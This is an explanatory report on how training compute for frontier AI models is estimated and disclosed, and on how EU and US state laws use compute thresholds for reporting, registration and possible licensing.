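# Training compute disclosure: what it shows about the cost of frontier AI models and whether compute-based licensing can work

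## Training compute, disclosure and licensing: the background

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, that total can run to 25 digits or more. Since 2023 governments have used it to decide which developers must give them information about their models, and some legislators and company heads have proposed requiring a licence to build sufficiently powerful models. Part of the case for licensing is that if only a handful of organisations can afford to train models at the largest scale, an authority would have only those few to license. Much of the evidence that outsiders have about the cost of training comes from compute figures, where developers disclose them.

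### Training runs and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. The parameters start out close to random. During training, the computer uses them to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with the next stretch until it has worked through the training data. The whole process is called a training run. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

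Developers train large models in stages. Pre-training on a huge and varied body of text builds general ability, then fine-tuning and other post-training prepare the model for use. Developers also run experiments, and some runs fail. The run that produces the released model is called the final training run. Estimates of training compute typically cover only the pre-training stage of that run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, though there is no standard way to count it.

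Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number a chip can perform each second. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) at one point spells out the unit of a proposed threshold for models as operations per second, which would make it a measure of hardware.

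The legal debate centres on two thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order of 2023, since revoked. Both are easier to grasp as numbers of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for training in the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and some 4,000 chips running constantly at top speed would need three months. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40 per cent of their top speed, the three-month run takes about 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 100,000 chips for three months, or 10,000 for two and a half years. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer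 are needed for the same number of operations.

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP is about 32 times that amount and 10^26 about 320 times. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) studied how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Using one of its methods, it estimated that 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be best spent on a model of 280 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. The estimate for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP was a trillion parameters and 26.5 trillion tokens, nearly 90 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

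A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. GPT-3 was one in 2020, but a model of the same ability would not be one now. Heim and Koessler use the term roughly as another name for advanced general-purpose models, while other writers reserve it for models that could seriously threaten public safety. The difference matters when lawmakers have to specify which models a law covers. Guha and colleagues collected the tests that various proposals have used for an "advanced" model, including dangerous capabilities, superiority to GPT-4, a compute threshold, and a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Compute has a clear advantage over the other tests because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

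### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

A model with more parameters can store more and finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn, but each extra parameter or token adds operations. Researchers have found that when developers increase both together, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. The curve is regular enough to use for forecasting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Lower error has generally brought more useful abilities, though less smoothly. Small versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The relationship also holds only for a given set of methods. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations,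 so models trained with equal compute in different years may not have the same abilities.

### Disclosure, reporting, registration and licensing

If a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a government could respond with any of four legal instruments. They differ in who learns about the run and whether anyone can stop it.

Public disclosure requires the developer to publish the figure. Companies that sell shares to the public must likewise publish their accounts. Guha and colleagues point out that this works well for company accounts because professional analysts explain them to everyone else and shareholders can sue if they are false. Some researchers similarly turn compute figures into cost estimates, but there is no comparable group of people with money at stake and a right to sue.

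In regulatory reporting, the developer sends its training compute figure to an authority, which may keep it confidential. Banks report suspicious transfers in a similar way. The public never sees the reports, and a bank can continue doing business without waiting for a reply.

Registration puts the developer or the model on an official list, and going ahead unlisted is an offence. In the United States, for example, a person who agrees to act as the agent of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not do the work unregistered. Wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. Anyone who files complete and truthful papers may proceed, because the department does not decide whether the client deserves an agent.

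A licence is permission that an authority can refuse or later revoke. In the United States, for example, nobody may build a nuclear power station until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed and approved the plans. Under a licensing rule, the developer of the imaginary training run would have to apply, show that it met the legal standard, and wait for a decision.

Guha and colleagues note that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and that some "registration" schemes function as licences. Whether an official can refuse permission is therefore a better guide to how a scheme works than its name. The two can also be combined. In the United States, every medical device manufacturer has to register, and the riskier devices may also need approval before sale. Even a disclosure requirement can act as a prohibition on smaller firms if only large firms can afford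 to produce the information.

### From open figures to a proposed licence, 2020 to 2023

For some years, the training compute of leading models could be found without any law requiring disclosure. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper shows the calculation, including parameters, tokens, operations per parameter per token, and the total. Researchers could compare such figures across companies. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has a table of training FLOP for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, ranging from a version of Google's LaMDA with 2.1 million parameters to Google's PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

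The GPT-4 report of March 2023 broke with this practice. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report's charts plot performance against compute to show that much smaller runs can predict GPT-4's performance, but OpenAI rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1, which means readers cannot tell how much compute any of the runs used.

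Outsiders had to guess GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written within weeks of the release, tried to estimate it from those charts. The older scaling laws gave around 17 trillion parameters, along with a quantity of training text that the paper could not account for. If GPT-4 was instead a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token, the estimate was around 1.1 trillion, about a fifteenth as large. More than a year later, Guha and colleagues still had to rely on a news article for GPT-4's size when they wrote in a law review about how to regulate such models.

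On 16 May 2023, two months after the report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he called for government intervention and proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing already contains much of the later debate. Asked for concrete reforms, Altman proposed an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence, along with safety standards and independent audits. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define what it covered, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though he was not sure it was the best. The threshold would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. He would prefer to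 license models by capability, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents.

He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning systems of broadly human ability or beyond, and not for what models could do in 2023. Summaries tend to omit this limit. Senator Lindsey Graham was more willing to license AI tools immediately and compared them to nuclear plants. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted licensing. She wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a framework that included an independent oversight body, licensing and registration. By November, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) had warned that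 a licensing agency and its standards could take years to set up and might strengthen the largest companies.

The company had just refused to publish its training compute when it suggested, half-heartedly, that compute could be the trigger for a licence. These positions are compatible, because a firm can want to keep a number from its competitors and still be willing to give it to a regulator in confidence. But if only the regulator sees the numbers, the public has to trust it about which companies are above the threshold, and independent researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

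### The argument for compute licensing and where it could fail

The argument for compute-based licensing is that reported compute shows frontier training is very expensive, so few developers can afford it. A government could then license those few and examine each one closely, without disturbing universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler emphasise that compute rises with cost, so a compute threshold applies to the organisations best able to bear the burden. But because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they recommend the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as the test of who may train a model. Licensing relies on the threshold more heavily. If a harmless model exceeds it, a reporting rule requires only some paperwork from the developer, while a licensing rule may require the developer to stop work until it gets an answer.

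The argument could fail because of the compute figures it starts from. Developers may not publish them, as OpenAI did not, or may leave out stages of training that others include. Converting operations to dollars requires further assumptions about chips, prices and how fully the hardware was used. The final run is also only part of what a developer spends, so a figure for that run can understate the cost of developing a new frontier model, while still being more than it would cost to imitate one.

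Expensive training also doesn't guarantee that the number of developers will stay small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found that improvements in algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. Hardware also gets cheaper. A fixed threshold would then miss capable models, while lowering it would cover more and more developers, including some of the small ones it was supposed to exempt. The high price of training frontier models is therefore good evidence about who can reach a capability first, but much weaker evidence about who will have it three years later.

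Having few applicants makes licensing manageable but does not make it effective. The authority would still need a standard for granting or refusing licences, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write one for models with no fixed use. It would also need ways to check the figures it received and to find undeclared training runs, including those abroad. Because a costly licence keeps newcomers out, the small number of developers that made licensing look practical could partly result from licensing itself.

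## How training compute is counted

Developers and outsiders work out training compute in two ways. They can count the operations the model's design requires, or they can multiply the time the chips spent on training by the chips' speed. *Estimation* explains how Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses both methods for its public database of AI models. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the figures it needs, because the second method usually requires guessing what share of the chips' peak speed was used.

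### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, the count comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which finds how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four, because every layer needs one calculation for how to change its own parameters and another for the error signal it sends to the previous layer.

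D counts a token every time the model is trained on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, give the example of a model trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, which makes D about 10 trillion.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published both the formula's inputs and its own compute figure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

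The formula leaves out some computation, mainly attention, the mechanism that lets the model relate each token to the others in a passage. Attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer. A benchmarking guide from Nvidia puts the total compute for one 8,192-token passage with this model at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, about 9 per cent more than the formula gives. Meta also finished pre-training with passages of up to 131,072 tokens, where attention takes far more compute. That stage used about 800 billion tokens, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion, and would add at least another 5 per cent.

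The formula in this form suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Using active parameters, its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times the correct figure and well over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

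### Counting the chip time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent.

Meta's model card, the fact sheet that accompanied the release, lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so at full speed those hours would have yielded 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. The operation count was 3.79 × 10^25, or 34.5 per cent of that maximum, which is the implied utilisation.

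Meta states a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training. Part of the gap must be lost time, because Meta's percentages seem to cover only the time when training is running, whereas chip-hours presumably include stoppages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected, and puts useful training time at just over 90 per cent of the total. Utilisation of 41 per cent for 90 per cent of the time averages 37 per cent. The omissions from the formula could account for the rest. Adding the 800 billion long-passage tokens raises the implied utilisation to 36 per cent, and adding Nvidia's 9 per cent for attention instead raises it to nearly 38. Together, lost time and these omissions are more than enough to explain the gap, but the published numbers do not show how much each contributed.

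The two methods therefore agree fairly well here, but only because Meta disclosed the inputs for both. An outsider with only the chip-hours and the stated 41 per cent utilisation would have estimated 4.5 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth too high. It is also easy to use the wrong chip-hours, because the model card gives a total of 39.3 million for all three Llama 3.1 models. Using that total for the largest model would make its utilisation look like 27 per cent.

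### When the inputs are missing

The error would grow quickly if Meta had disclosed less. With the chip-hours but no utilisation figure, an outsider would have to assume the usual 30 to 50 per cent and would get between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations. If the outsider also did not know whether the chips worked with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, the upper end would double to 1.1 × 10^26, because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If the outsider's estimate of the run's length could also be half or twice the true figure, the range would stretch from 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26.

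A missing token count makes the other method just as unreliable. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens. Someone who assumed the same count for the 405B model would have estimated 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost nine times too low and would have wrongly put the model below the EU threshold.

Even an official calculation can get utilisation wrong. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines estimates that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100 hours at an assumed 50 per cent utilisation. Under the 6ND formula, that figure implies about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. Either utilisation was far below 50 per cent or much of the chips' time went on something else. *UberWeb* counts 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size trained on 9 trillion tokens.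 The two figures fall on either side of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission treats as the sign that a model is general-purpose.

For closed models, outsiders often have neither set of inputs. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Where there are no usable reports, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. It gathers models whose compute and scores are both known, and for each of many benchmarks it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then reads off the compute that would match the closed model's score. It can limit the comparison to models with similarly efficient training methods. Epoch AI used this approach to put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, and labels the figure low-precision.

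This technique is weak because it assumes the same relationship between compute and performance that a compute threshold relies on. A developer with unusually good methods would get high scores from little compute, so the curve would overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI itself advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

The institute gives each figure one of three confidence labels, each meant as a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. It labels figures that a developer reports directly "confident", along with hardware estimates where only the utilisation is missing. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. The speculative interval around an estimate of 3 × 10^25 runs from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, which includes both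 legal thresholds. Such an estimate may be good enough for charting long-run trends, but a regulator could hardly use it to decide whether a particular developer needed a licence.

There is little public information about the training compute of closed frontier models released in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated that frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year. If that pace continued, some later runs were probably larger, but Epoch AI had not published a higher figure for any of them, though smaller or rougher estimates may exist for particular 2026 models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), launched that month, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. Capacity limits how large a training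 run could have been, but it does not show how much compute went into any one model.

### What belongs in the count

Even with perfect records, the total depends on which computing counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the research on scaling laws relates performance to pre-training compute, and that downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean endless re-measurement. They also argued in 2024 that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, usually around 1 per cent as much as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. This last argument fails for any developer that puts a large share of its compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Their paper also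 cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

Three sets of rules show how far the definitions diverge. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is a set of recommendations from an industry body whose members include the leading developers. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is a statute with a threshold of 10^26 operations. (The duties that follow from crossing a threshold are a separate matter.)

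| Computing used for | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission (10^25 threshold) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | No specific rule | Counts, unless the data are public | No specific rule |
| Discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded if only people learnt from them | No specific rule |
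| Training a teacher model for distillation | No specific rule | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Accuracy required | Approximations may shift the total by up to 5% | Within 30% of the reported estimate | None stated |

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. Developers routinely discard samples this way. During post-training, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best one. The general rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission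 counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

Discarded runs are the largest exclusion. The Frontier Model Forum leaves them out because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. The Commission uses a slightly different test, excluding experiments that improved the model only through what the developer's staff learnt. Both rules tie the count to the model but leave out most of the work behind it. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

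In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. If the developer instead starts from an older model's parameters, the older model's compute does count. These rules can make a small model's count look oddly low. Meta found that its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Pre-training the 8-billion-parameter model took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what the 405-billion-parameter model took, and its count excludes the compute used to train any larger model that supplied its data.

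Meta's "code expert" is a borderline case. Meta split off a copy of the 405B model partway through training and trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly of computer code. It then used the copy to help collect human annotations and to write training examples for the main model. The extra training took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The copy never became part of the released model, which suggests leaving its compute out, but it was more than an experiment because it helped produce the main model's training data. The Commission's exclusions for teachers and auxiliary models probably cover it, though a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

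The Forum and the Commission both count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. This keeps the arithmetic simple. It also means that a developer that switches to 8-bit training on H100s could reach a threshold with about half the chip time, and so at lower cost.

### When someone else modifies the model

Firms often further train another developer's model. The European Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The further training Meta did to produce its own code expert would have fallen far short of that threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

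A firm that modifies a model but neither knows nor can estimate the original's training compute has to use a substitute figure. If the original is in the EU's systemic-risk category, the firm becomes a provider when its own compute reaches a third of 10^25 FLOP. For models far above the 10^25 threshold, a developer that keeps its compute secret therefore leaves its customers with a much stricter limit. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a firm that knew the figure could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider, while a firm that did not know it could use only 3.3 × 10^24, a fiftieth as much.

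SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It has no one-third rule, so on a literal reading, even a slight modification of a model already past 10^26 produces another model past 10^26.

### One model, two sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 7 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the training text came from a larger model with 400 billion active parameters, which generated 2.5 trillion tokens. The developer kept 500 billion of them and did not publish any. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per active parameter per token, so this step took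 2 × 400 billion × 2.5 trillion, or 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

If only pre-training counts, as Heim and Koessler prefer, the total is 8.4 × 10^24. Adding the later training stages that SB 53 lists brings it to 9.0 × 10^24, which is still below 10^25. The Commission's method also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and puts the model over the EU threshold. The total passes the threshold only because the method includes text the developer generated but rejected. Counting only the tokens it kept would give 9.4 × 10^24. If training the larger model had taken 4 × 10^25, a rule that also counted the training of teacher models would bring the total to 5.1 × 10^25.

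The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true total, so this model could also be reported as below the threshold. If the developer's best estimate were 9.0 × 10^24, it would meet that standard even though the true total is 1.1 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring pre-training compute is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 per cent discrepancy equals little more than two months of growth. This is a fair point about the leading developers, whose next models will probably be far above a threshold however compute is counted. It is less convincing for a company that plans to stay just below the threshold, since it can choose between pre-training, synthetic data and distillation partly according to which the regulator counts.

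## What developers publish and what the law makes them report

How a developer counts training compute matters only if someone outside the company sees the result. Outsiders rarely see it for the most capable models, and the laws in force in 2026 have changed this less than one might expect from their compute thresholds.

### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, awards developers up to 100 points for what they disclose. Its questions on compute cover the final training run, the hardware and time it took, and total compute including research and development. In the 2025 edition the average score across 13 companies was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall reflects new questions and newly added companies, so it is weak evidence that firms had become more secretive. The index provides firmer evidence that compute and training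 data were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Overall, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI, which carried out the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, scored 14.

The 2025 system cards for two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, describe safety tests at length but give no figure for training compute. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, also closed, gives slightly more detail. It names the type of chip and states that Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 chips each, but it omits the number of groups and the length of the run, which outsiders need in order to use the hardware method.

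Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally publish more. They also have less to protect, because anyone with the files can count the parameters. The developer need only add the number of training tokens for outsiders to apply the 6ND formula, as they can for these four models:

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
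| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | Arcee AI | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

All four are below half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B shows that a developer can publish full figures for a model above 10^25, but the models whose compute is easiest to work out mostly fall below the thresholds. The totals also leave out post-training, for which developers tend to publish less. DeepSeek's 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, gives the post-training budget as a share of the pre-training cost, more than 10 per cent, rather than as a total.

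OpenAI has disclosed training compute for some models and withheld it for others. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and reported that training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. Assuming 30 to 50 per cent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Two days later it released GPT-5 without a comparable figure. In 2023 it had cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's compute. The difference between the 2025 releases fits the competitive reason better, since OpenAI was giving gpt-oss away and selling GPT-5, but safety could also explain it because gpt-oss was less capable.

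### What the law makes them report

Six sets of rules, two of them now defunct, have tied duties to training compute:

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer hands over | To whom and when | Must the public see the compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Model above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences; very large computing clusters | Training activities, security measures, safety-test results; location and power of clusters | US government, on an ongoing basis | No |
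| Commerce Department proposal (never in force) | Training run above 10^26, or a very large cluster, under way or planned within six months | Notice of the activity, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, quarterly; answers within 30 days | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for notification; any general-purpose model for documentation, with some open-source exemptions | Notification with supporting information; technical documentation, including compute | Commission within two weeks; documentation on request | No |
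| California's SB 53 | 10^26; extra duties for large companies | Transparency report and incident reports; from large companies, a safety framework and risk summaries | Public at release; state within 15 days of discovering an incident and, for risk summaries, usually every three months | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Public at release; state within 72 hours for incidents and every two years for the statement | No |
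| Illinois' SB 315 | As in California | Much the same as New York, plus annual audits | Public at release; state within 72 hours for incidents | No |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the statute to compel developers to report. The order required owners of computing clusters to disclose how much computing power each cluster had. It also required developers to report their training "activities", but it did not specifically mention the FLOP total. Officials could presumably have obtained that figure by asking about a run.

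The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have required companies to report each quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The department would then have sent them questions. Because the rule covered planned runs, officials would often have learnt about a large model before it existed, which is earlier than they could from a transparency report published at release. The Defense Production Act generally keeps companies' answers to such questions confidential.

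President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2026 order has no compute trigger. It leaves the choice of threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

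States kept the compute threshold from Biden's executive order after the order itself ended, but they attached different duties to it. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note by the law firm McDermott, notes that the 10^26 figure in the Illinois bill matches the order's reporting threshold. CSIS traces the high thresholds in US bills generally to the order.

### The European Union's route to the figure

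The EU has the clearest legal right to training compute figures. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training begins. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it places in the systemic-risk category, while protecting trade secrets.

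Developers of general-purpose models, including models trained with well below 10^25 floating-point operations, must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. An annex to the Act lists the contents of this documentation, which include the computing resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the systemic-risk category. The public gets a summary of the training data but has no right to the compute figure.

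The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns these requirements into a standard form with entries for the amount of computation and how the developer measured it. Developers fill it in for the authorities, and the Code only encourages them to consider publishing some of it. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not include the form. Both must still comply with the Act in some other way.

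These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may still lack complete documentation for some older models.

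### Whether the states ask for the number

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 does not require a company whose model exceeds that threshold to report how much compute it used in training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the threshold in the definition of a frontier model but in none of the reporting duties.

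Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. These requirements do not include compute, and neither do the ten subjects the framework must cover, which range from cybersecurity to internal use of models.

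The law does not require developers to include compute figures in their confidential reports. An incident report gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the bill, records that an earlier draft would have made such risk assessments public. The legislature also dropped mandatory audits to meet opponents' concerns. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction, but they do not need to redact compute figures because the law does not require them to publish any.

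SB 53 also does not require a company to tell California that it has crossed the threshold. Each company determines for itself whether it is covered and, if so, starts complying. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) therefore advises businesses to do their own threshold analysis. When the law passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, relied on outside analysts' estimates to explain that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. A published transparency report does not prove that a company has crossed the threshold, because companies issued such documents before any law required them.

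By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether others can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first test but badly on the second as long as developers keep their compute figures private. The department could recommend that developers disclose their compute, or that the law use a trigger outsiders can observe more easily.

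New York's law comes closer to making developers report training compute. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue test. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires nearly the same transparency report as SB 53, and neither report has to include compute. But a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

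This is registration, since the law gives the office no power to refuse a complete statement. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, along with anything else the office requires. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation. It could probably require developers to report training compute without a new statute, although they would probably object that the figure is a trade secret. New York therefore offers the easiest legal route in the United States to mandatory reporting of training compute, and possibly to its publication.

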